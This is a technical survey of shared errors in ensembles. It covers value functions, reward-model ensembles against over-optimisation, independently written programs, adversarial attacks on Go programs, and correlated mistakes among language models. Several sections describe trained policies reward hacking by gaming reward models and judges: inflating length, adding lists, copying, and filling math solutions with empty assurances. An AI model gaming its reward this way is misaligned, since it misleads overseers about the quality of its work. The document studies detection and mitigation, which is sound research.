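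Lagging estimates are too high while true values fall and too low while they rise, whereas a constant bias keeps its sign. Suppose the average residual is +0.75 during a fall and −0.15 during a rise at the same speed. Half the sum, 0.30, is the constant bias, and half the difference, 0.45, is the error from lag. An average over all of training would show only the constant bias.

Noise in the returns can hide such an error or look like one. If the returns have a standard deviation of 5, measuring a lag of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.15 takes about 1,100 independent returns. A longer window reduces the noise but may mix periods of rising and falling values.

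### A fresh member trained on recent data

Nikishin and colleagues' experiment with the failing agent's buffer suggests a more direct test of whether old networks or old data cause an error:

1. Freeze the policy, collect recent episodes under it and set some of them aside.
2. Train a network with random starting weights on the remaining recent episodes. Use measured returns as its targets, or let it bootstrap from its own estimates.
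3. Train another fresh network on the whole replay buffer.
4. Compare both, and the old ensemble's average, with the returns in the episodes set aside.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both fresh networks beat the old average | The old networks can no longer use their data well |
| Only the network trained on recent data does | Old data in the buffer mislead every member |
| Neither does | The cause lies elsewhere, or recent data are too few |

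The fresh network needs targets that don't come from the old ensemble, because otherwise it would inherit the ensemble's errors. Its predictions will also be noisier than the ensemble's average. If their random part has a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.8 from the old average could easily be noise. Averaging ten fresh networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.32, provided their errors are independent. The networks may still share errors caused by a small recent sample, so repeating the test on separate batches of episodes is safer.

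### Whether members can still learn

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a test by Lyle and colleagues that measures how well a network can fit new random labels. To apply it to an ensemble, a researcher could train a copy of every member and a new network of the same design on the same inputs and random targets for a fixed number of updates. If every copy ends with a much larger error than the new network, the members have all lost plasticity.

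One set of random targets may happen to be hard for a particular network, so the researcher should repeat the test with several sets. The learning rate and the number of updates also affect the result. A failure shows that the members will adapt badly to change, but it doesn't show the size or sign of their current value errors.

A network can also pass the test and still be damaged. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes failure to fit changed training data from failure to generalise to new inputs, and Igl and colleagues' classifiers had only the second problem. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) notes that researchers can mistake ordinary overfitting for lost plasticity.

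Counting inactive neurons is quicker but harder to interpret. The same 2024 paper shows that existing rules for deciding when to reset a unit can raise many false alarms. In the drone experiments, MAPPO had the most inactive neurons, a sign of poor health. But it also had the highest feature rank, a measure of how varied a network's internal signals are, which suggested good health.

### A change-point test on the averaged residual

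A change-point test looks for the moment at which a series of measurements shifts. Lee and Lee mention one such test, CUSUM, as a way to detect changes in rewards or state transitions. Applied to the ensemble's average residual, it works as follows:

1. Measure the mean and standard deviation of the residual during a stable period.
2. For each new episode, take one residual, subtract that mean and divide by that standard deviation.
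3. Subtract an allowance, such as 0.5, and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, such as 5. Keep a second total for shifts in the other direction.

After an upward shift of one standard deviation, the first total rises by 0.5 per episode on average and reaches the limit after about ten episodes. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the two totals together raise a false alarm about once every 465 episodes. Using every step of an episode would cause more false alarms, because returns from neighbouring steps share most of their rewards.

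The test can miss small shifts. If single returns have a standard deviation of 5, a lag of 0.45 is 0.09 standard deviations, well below the allowance. Averaging 1,000 episodes into each measurement would raise the lag to about 2.8 standard deviations but would delay the alarm. An error already present during the stable period becomes part of the baseline, so the test cannot detect it at any sample size.

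Learning can also trigger an alarm when the environment has not changed, because each update changes both the predictions and the policy. Running a frozen copy of the ensemble and its policy alongside the learning agent distinguishes these alarms from ones caused by the environment. If the frozen copy's residual shifts by more than chance would explain, the environment has changed.

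## Experiments that optimise against an ensemble of reward models

The tests so far measure errors at whatever states and actions come up, whereas an optimiser searches for the inputs that an ensemble scores highest, which tend to be ones its members overrate. In a large ensemble, the error that remains after averaging is mostly shared, so if the score rises but an outside measure of quality does not, the search has probably found a shared error.

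Most experiments of this kind use reward models, because developers routinely train language models against them. The reward model's score often keeps rising after the answers have started to get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

### How a search amplifies a rare error

There are two common ways to optimise against a reward model. Best-of-n selection, described earlier, keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself, which is then the policy. It maximises

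average score − λ × KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A smaller λ lets the policy move further.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 contains a stock phrase, and every ensemble member overrates such answers by 3. If all answers are otherwise equal in quality and score, optimisation makes the phrase more common:

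| Optimisation | Answers with the phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Best of 64 | 6% |
| Best of 1,024 | 64% |
| RLHF, λ = 1 | 2% |
| RLHF, λ = 0.5 | 29% |
| RLHF, λ = 0.3 | 96% |

There is a 90% chance that a random sample of 100 answers from the starting model contains no example of the phrase. The figures are the same for an ensemble of any size, though real training may stop well short of the best policy.

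### Ensembles trained on synthetic labels

The strongest results in favour of ensembles come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human judges, to choose the better answer in each training pair and later to measure the quality of the optimised answers. The ensembles had five smaller reward models, trained on the same pairs and differing only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

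"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" combined the reward models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over single models, and by up to about 75% when labels were flipped. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were flipped.

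Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in RLHF. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising variance across its members reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01). A single reward model required λ = 0.2, which lowered the final quality considerably.

Disagreement between the members helps explain these results. With flipped labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy that maximised the mean was therefore exploiting answers that some members rated much higher than others did. The variance penalty can discourage this, but not the exploitation of errors that all five members share.

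The gold model also limits which shared errors the experiment can reveal. If it scores long answers higher for no good reason, a member that learns to do the same counts as correct. Mistakes that human labels would pass to every member therefore do not appear, although the members can still share errors in imitating the gold model.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found a similar benefit with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Three separate reward models and a single network with three output heads reached similar gold scores. The heads share almost all their weights, so most of the benefit did not require separate networks. Ghasemipour and colleagues, however, found that ensembles of value functions with shared weights mostly failed in mazes.

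A theoretical argument also favours averaging. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a learned reward is close to the true reward on the starting model's answers, improvements in the learned reward carry over to the true one. It also derives how quickly averaging reward models brings the learned reward closer to the true one. But averaging does not remove errors that all the models share. In the stock-phrase example, the root-mean-square error on the starting model's answers is about 0.095 for any number of members. Although this error is small, enough optimisation still makes the overrated answers common.

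### Weak warnings from disagreement

A penalty on disagreement works best if the members disagree most where they are most wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether they do, using summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned all the members from one pretrained language model, giving each a new random final layer and a random half of the comparisons. To measure errors, they trained another reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained the ensemble on labels sampled from those predictions.

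The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. The true correlation could be weaker still, because mistakes that the reference model shared with the ensemble did not count as errors. In a separate test with human labels, choosing the comparisons that the members disagreed about most did not improve accuracy over choosing at random.

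Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Coste and colleagues' members also shared a pretrained model, yet penalising their disagreement still helped. Disagreement can therefore be useful against a policy optimised towards extreme scores, even if it is a weak guide to errors in ordinary answers.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

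Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, directly tested the effect of pretraining. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they fine-tuned every version with five more seeds, producing 25 reward models at each size.

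The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. The first two used human preferences, and the third used a data set about whether one text follows from another.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their mean accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Optimisation revealed larger differences. Eisenstein and colleagues let one reward model pick the best of 64 summaries, then had the others score its choices:

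| Scores from | One random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose | 0.673 | 2.881 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.673 | 2.631 | 1.96 |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.673 | 2.349 | 1.68 |

About 0.25 of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one fine-tuning run. Another 0.28 came from preferences shared only by models with the same pretraining. The remaining 1.68 includes any error common to all 25 models, so it may not all be real improvement.

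The team then built ensembles of five reward models. A fine-tune ensemble used one pretrained version with five fine-tuning seeds, while a pretrain ensemble used five differently pretrained versions. Reward models trained on preferences learn only differences between scores, so one model could add 5 to every score for a given prompt and fit the data equally well. Such offsets would make the median or minimum of several models' scores meaningless, so the team also trained each model to push the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

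For the first outside evaluator, Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned a larger T5 model on the same task data. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this evaluator scored the optimised answer above the starting model's answer. These are the best-of-n results at the largest size, using mean scores for the ensembles:

| Reward model | Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
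| Single model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Pretraining the members differently accounted for more than half of the ensemble's advantage on summaries but only about a third on dialogue. Unlike in Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels, averaging the members' scores was usually the best rule or close to it. More cautious rules did slightly better on Reddit summaries with the smaller reward models, whose errors may have varied more between members.

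RLHF moved the policy further and caused clear over-optimisation. The next table gives the T5 evaluator's average score for Reddit summaries when the team reduced λ from 0.03 to 0.01, again using mean scores for the ensembles:

| Size of reward models | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
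| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, stronger optimisation lowered quality in all three cases, though least for the pretrain ensemble. With the middle size, it raised quality only for the pretrain ensemble. With the largest, it raised quality in all three cases, and the two kinds of ensemble reached almost the same quality.

The second evaluator was PaLM-2-Large, a Google language model that was not trained on the preference data. The researchers asked it to choose the better of two answers, presented the answers in both orders, and took a majority vote over repeated responses. It also rated ensembles above single models. After RLHF, however, its ratings showed more over-optimisation than the T5 evaluator's, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

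The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. Like the biased anchor described earlier, it probably shared some of the ensemble's errors and so overrated hacked policies.

### Five flaws that survived averaging

By comparing trained policies with the starting model and the preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues identified five flaws that averaging did not prevent. They used pretrain ensembles of the middle size, and also trained policies against individual members:

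| Task | Change during training | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Lists rose to about 50% of answers | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post doubled | A slight preference for copying |
| News summaries | Summaries became much shorter | Not applicable |
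| News summaries | Fewer numbers appeared | Not applicable |

For length and copying, training greatly exaggerated a slight preference in the data. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. People may still have preferred lists for certain prompts, which the overall percentages would not show.

The members did not all favour lists equally. Policies trained on three of the five members reached about 50%, as did the policy trained on the ensemble. An ensemble can make an error that only some of its members make. If three members overrate lists by 5 and two score them correctly, the average overrates them by 3.

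On the news task, the ensembles did little better than single models, and varying the pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model led the policy to write short summaries because these were an easy way to avoid factual mistakes.

They attribute the failure to extrapolation. An ensemble's disagreement can be informative near the boundary between better and worse answers in the training data. But as the policy moves far from that boundary, the members may all extend the same pattern and still agree closely.

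Suppose five members learn from summaries of 20 to 40 words that each extra word adds between 0.09 and 0.11 to the score, with the five slopes evenly spaced. If quality stops improving at 40 words, an 80-word summary is no better than a 40-word one, but the members score it between 3.6 and 4.4 higher, with a standard deviation of only 0.28. Subtracting the standard deviation reduces the average gain from 4.0 to 3.7, so the longer summary still scores much higher.

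This account fits the results, but the experiments did not isolate extrapolation as the cause. Biased labels, similar pretraining text and the shared network design could each have contributed, and all of them affect how ensemble members extrapolate.

### Tracking the outputs during training

The comparison that revealed these flaws can also serve as a routine check:

1. Choose simple statistics, such as length, the share of answers with lists, or the amount of copying.
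2. Calculate each one separately for the preferred and rejected answers in the training data.
3. Train one policy against the ensemble and one against each member, recording the statistics at regular intervals.
4. When a statistic moves far outside its range in the data, have people or an independent evaluator compare answers with and without the feature.

If a feature of the answers, such as the use of lists, becomes more or less common after optimising against only one member, this suggests a preference specific to that member, whereas a similar shift under all members suggests a shared preference. Such features are easy to count, and the changes can be large. If 8% of answers contain lists, a sample of 400 gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect a rise to 15%.

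Step 4 matters because a shared preference may be correct. For example, people might want longer answers than the training data contain. The statistics detect only features that someone thought to count, and Eisenstein and colleagues found their five by hand.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) adds a correctness check to this kind of tracking. Every ten training steps, its policies answer 100 problems twice. For each type of flaw, the study records the share of the 200 answers that have the flaw and are wrong, but that the judge still approves. The study counts exploitation as starting when this share has risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. Unlike a count of lists, this measure excludes harmless changes in style, but it requires problems with known answers. The runs used judge models as the only source of reward.

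### Four evaluators from different developers

Ensemble members with more varied origins might avoid the flaws that five versions of T5 shared. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their policy, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote solutions. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator model gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?"

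Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% when the policy acted as its own evaluator, almost matching the result of training on the true answers. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times.

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators. One was still the policy itself, and the others were fixed models: Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, and Mistral-Nemo from Mistral AI and Nvidia. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded even when the solutions were wrong.

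Averaging log probabilities should make such an ensemble sensitive to a single low score. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is lower than if all four give it 50%. A policy can therefore gain little by exploiting errors in three evaluators while the fourth still gives "Yes" a very low probability.

This evidence is still limited because only three of the four evaluators were fixed, and in an earlier test accuracy had already started to decline when SmolLM3 was the sole evaluator. Rentschler and Roberts also show the collapse only as a curve, without reporting its size in numbers or the individual evaluators' scores, so it is unclear how evenly the four shared the error.

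A further experiment included the true answer in some of the evaluation prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of prompts included it and declined only slightly when 1% did. The experiment extended the single-evaluator method, so it does not show how often an ensemble would need the true answer. But it suggests that a few reliable checks can prevent a failure that adding three evaluators did not prevent.

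### What a search can miss

A policy can exploit only the errors it discovers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test with judges deliberately biased towards particular words, formats, tones or self-praise. The test covered each of these four biases on two data sets. In two of the eight settings, the policy did not exploit the bias, and the paper suggests that the rewarded behaviour was too rare there for the policy to find it within the available training. Similarly, in one run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the policy produced only 5 answers of the tracked types in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never began.

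The absence of reward hacking is weak evidence that an ensemble has no shared error, because optimisation can miss an error that exists. Longer training, a different starting policy or examples of suspected flaws could make the search more thorough.

A policy can still exploit a reward model after the errors that a search finds have been fixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a new reward model using examples of the behaviours that a policy had exploited. Its accuracy on test data was similar to the original's. When a policy was trained against it, scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploited behaviours were new. The experiment used one reward model at a time, but a repaired ensemble would need a new search for the same reason.

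An unchanged score on a general outside benchmark is poor evidence that a policy has kept a narrower skill. In the tests with biased judges, policies that had exploited a bias got worse at the tasks they had trained for, but some showed little decline on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

### Applying the test to value functions

Many methods, such as REDQ, train a policy against an ensemble of value functions. Except in offline learning, the agent then tries the actions it has learned to favour, and the resulting rewards can correct the ensemble. But most reward models stay fixed while a policy trains against them.

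To test a value ensemble in a simulator, a researcher can use extra members to separate the two kinds of error:

1. Train two groups of members in the same way and on the same data, then freeze both groups and the policy.
2. In each of many saved states, search for the action with the highest average value according to the first group.
3. Take that action once, follow the frozen policy afterwards, and record the return.
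4. Compare the first group's average prediction, the second group's and the measured return.

Suppose that, averaged over all the states, the first group's estimate is 14, the second group's is 12 and the return is 8. The search favoured actions that the first group happened to overrate, but the second group's own randomness did not affect the choice. The gap of 2 between the groups is therefore member-specific error, and the gap of 4 between the second group and the returns is error that both groups share.

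Repeating the test with randomly chosen actions gives a baseline. If the shared error for random actions is only 0.5, the large errors are concentrated in the actions that optimisation favours, and an average over ordinary actions would have largely missed them. The test can separate shared errors from private ones only if the second group has its own targets. If both groups learn from targets built from the first group's predictions, the second group can learn the first group's private errors, which would then look like shared ones.

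## Shared errors in systems built by different groups

An ensemble usually has one designer, who gives its members similar data and similar networks. Systems built by different groups have fewer obvious reasons to make the same errors, so combining them might reduce shared errors. Evidence on this comes from conventional software, Go programs and language models, but only the Go programs contain learned value functions.

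### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, programmers separately write versions of a program from one specification, all the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs. Some engineers proposed testing software by running two versions side by side and treating every agreement as correct. This test would miss any fault the versions shared.

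Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and the two universities used different computers and compilers. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

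Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But the failures coincided far more often than the versions' individual failure rates would predict:

| Versions failing on the same case | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | About 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

Versions written at different universities still shared errors. One version from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

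All the programmers worked from the same specification, but an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities, and Knight and Leveson did not think it caused the common faults. They traced some of these faults to similar misunderstandings. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers when numerical precision is limited. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made more than one version fail on only eight cases. The same mistake in two designs therefore need not cause errors on the same inputs, and the only way to find out whether it does is to compare their outputs.

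About half of the faults involved more than one version. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may catch faults unique to one version more easily than shared ones. If so, improving each version separately could make failures rarer but increase the share that coincide.

The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the experiment used only one task. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assume independent failures can overstate the reliability of voting, not that voting is useless.

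### A common weakness in Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches through possible continuations using a policy that suggests moves and a value function that estimates its chance of winning. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it lost to human amateurs.

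The adversary exploited KataGo's tendency to misjudge large groups of stones that form a loop. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. Its value function learns from the results of finished games, so the error can arise without bootstrapping.

Without further training, the same adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two systems built by other groups. These low rates probably understate the shared weakness, because the adversary planned its moves as if its opponent were KataGo. A human expert who had studied the adversary's games used its strategy to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, and other players then used it to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

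The programs had different weights and developers, but most or all of them used convolutional networks, which evaluate positions by building up from local patterns. They also learned mainly by playing against themselves, as AlphaZero had. To test whether the convolutional networks explained the shared error, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a program that used a vision transformer instead. It learned only from its own games, so it could not pick up the error from KataGo's. The researchers also tested versions of KataGo that had trained on examples of the weakness.

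The table gives the adversaries' win rates. "Visits" are the positions a program examines before each move, and more visits generally make the program harder to beat.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 version | 4,096 | Original | 97.3% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | Original | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | Original | 3.5% |
| Transformer program | 512 | Original | 2.5% |
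| Transformer program | 65,536 | Retrained against it | 78% |
| KataGo, retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Retrained | 42% |

Testing with a fixed adversary can greatly underestimate a program's vulnerability. Against the transformer program, the original adversary won only 2.5% of games, but a retrained one won 78%, even though the program searched far more positions. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo could be similarly vulnerable, and retraining an adversary against each would test this.

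Retraining KataGo protected it well against the original adversary but not against new ones that exploited variants of the same weakness. The retraining did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the version from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits.

The transformer result shows that the weakness does not depend on convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to judge such positions. But every program they tested learned through self-play, so they could not tell whether the cause is self-play or a more general limitation of deep learning. Testing equally strong programs trained in another way would help to answer this.

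Wang and colleagues also found that an attack on a late version of KataGo worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Win rates depend on the policy and the search as well as the value function, so they do not measure how much value error the programs share.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on many correct answers even if their errors are unrelated. Their data came from two public leaderboards:

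| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random baseline is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more common than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, which attract 60%, 20% and 20% of mistakes. Two models that err independently would then agree 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of the time when both are wrong. For agreement to reach 60%, one wrong option would have to attract about three-quarters of all mistakes. Incorrect answer keys would also raise the agreement rate.

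Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm, after adjusting for the other characteristics measured. On HuggingFace, a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after these adjustments. Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives each option, not just its final choice. A preliminary analysis in the paper suggests that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthens the trend.

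Models from different companies may not have been developed separately. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Suppose a judge and a second model each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and both are right on 60. Both are then wrong on 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of those, and the judge's answers serve as the answer key, the second model scores 60 + 12 = 72. It gains 12 points from shared errors and loses 10 on questions that only it answered correctly. In the leaderboard data, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's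 own developer or family.

### Effective votes and joint failures

Afrin and Shihab cite two 2026 papers on how correlated errors affect a panel of models. Kohli measures the effective number of votes in a panel of judges, which corresponds to the effective size of an ensemble.

Chen shows that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together. A small example illustrates why. Three models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on 10:

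| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that exactly one model gets wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Questions that exactly two get wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Questions that all three get wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Questions on which most models are wrong | 10 | 30 |

In both panels, every pair has a correlation of 0.375 and the effective size is about 1.7. Only the first panel ever fails completely, but a majority vote is wrong three times as often with the second.

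To estimate how often every member of an ensemble greatly overvalues the same action, a researcher has to count joint errors directly, as Knight and Leveson did, because the variance of the averaged value estimate does not measure that frequency. Estimating the rate of rare joint errors requires many tests.

### Where different developers helped

The study of numerical estimates by Fortuna and Bertalanič compares repeated answers from one model with answers from different models. Its results for teams of five were:

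| Team | Correlation of errors | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers from one model | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.9% to 15.4% |
| One answer from each of five developers' models | 0.61 | 25.8% |

The ranges in the first row cover ten models. The mixed team's average error was 1.45 powers of ten, compared with 1.95 for its average member and 1.80 for its best. It did better than every member, despite an effective size of only about 1.45, because some of the models' biases partly cancelled.

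The models still shared much of their error. The average correlation between two models' biases was 0.63 across all ten models, and on 31.5% of questions every model erred in the same direction. If each model were equally likely to err either way, independently of the others, this would happen on about 0.2% of questions. Some of the overlap came from implausible reference answers. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed questions where the models' median answer was more than 1,000 times too high or too low, the correlation fell to 0.41 and the share of questions with all errors in one direction to 19.1%. This filter may also have removed some real shared errors, since a question that all the models got badly wrong would look the same as one with a bad reference answer.

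Mixed teams were less successful when they voted on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The same five models reached 39.8% accuracy by majority vote, 7.8 points above their average member but 2.5 points below the strongest. Another team, the best combination of five models on half of the questions, reached 83.2% on the other half, where its strongest member scored 86.8%. In an equal vote, several weak models can outvote a strong one, so a team can do worse than its best member even when its members make fairly different errors.

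### Correcting an error that different models share

Besides combining models, researchers can estimate a shared error and subtract it. The six language models in Zerhoudi's survey experiment came from four families but still shared much of their error, and a correction learned from seven countries reduced it in five others. To check whether subtracting any number would have produced the same gain, Zerhoudi swapped the corrections between unrelated questions. The average error then typically rose to 24.6 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without any correction.

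The correction helped more when the shared error was more constant across countries. Zerhoudi divided the questions into three groups by how much of the error was the same in each of the first seven countries. The correction reduced the error in the other countries by 1.9 points in the group with the least constant error and by 12.3 points in the group with the most constant error.

A similar correction might work for value functions. If every member overvalued a robot's actions by about 4 in each of several buildings, an engineer could subtract 4 from the estimates in a new building. This would help only if the cause of the error were also present there, and the engineer would need some measured returns from the new building to check. Subtracting the same amount from every action's value would not change the robot's choices, so to correct a bad choice, the engineer would have to estimate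 each action's error separately.

### How the test items affect the result

The measured overlap depends on which inputs a study includes. Suppose that two models make independent mistakes on any given question, and that each has a 5% chance of error on easy questions and a 65% chance on hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the average error rate is 35% and the variance of the error rate across questions is 0.3² = 0.09. The correlation between the models' errors is then

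0.09/(0.35 × 0.65) = 0.40

If the same models were tested on only easy questions, or only hard ones, the correlation would be zero.

The correlation of 0.40 is still real, and a large panel of such models would usually vote wrongly on the hard questions. But the correlation does not show whether the models share training data, a network design or only a difficult set of questions. It also cannot predict how often they will fail together on a set with a different mix of easy and hard questions.

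In the survey experiment, the amount of error the models shared depended on what they were estimating. In an additional analysis of questions with ordered answers, the models shared 58% of the variance in their errors about differences between countries and 94% of the variance in their errors about the whole distribution of answers.

Ordinary test items can also miss a shared error. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited its weakness before they trained an adversary to look for weaknesses. A random sample of ordinary games would probably have contained few of the positions that KataGo misjudged. But a test of only those positions would make Go programs look far more alike than they are in normal play.

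Finding the cause of a shared error requires systems that differ in known ways. Systems from independent groups usually differ in several respects at once, and their developers may not disclose their data or methods. An experimenter could instead train Go programs with two network designs and two training methods, in all four combinations, and compare their signed value errors on the same positions. If the error persisted with both network designs but disappeared with one of the training methods, the training method would be the likely cause. Each combination would need several training runs, and the programs would have to be about equally strong.
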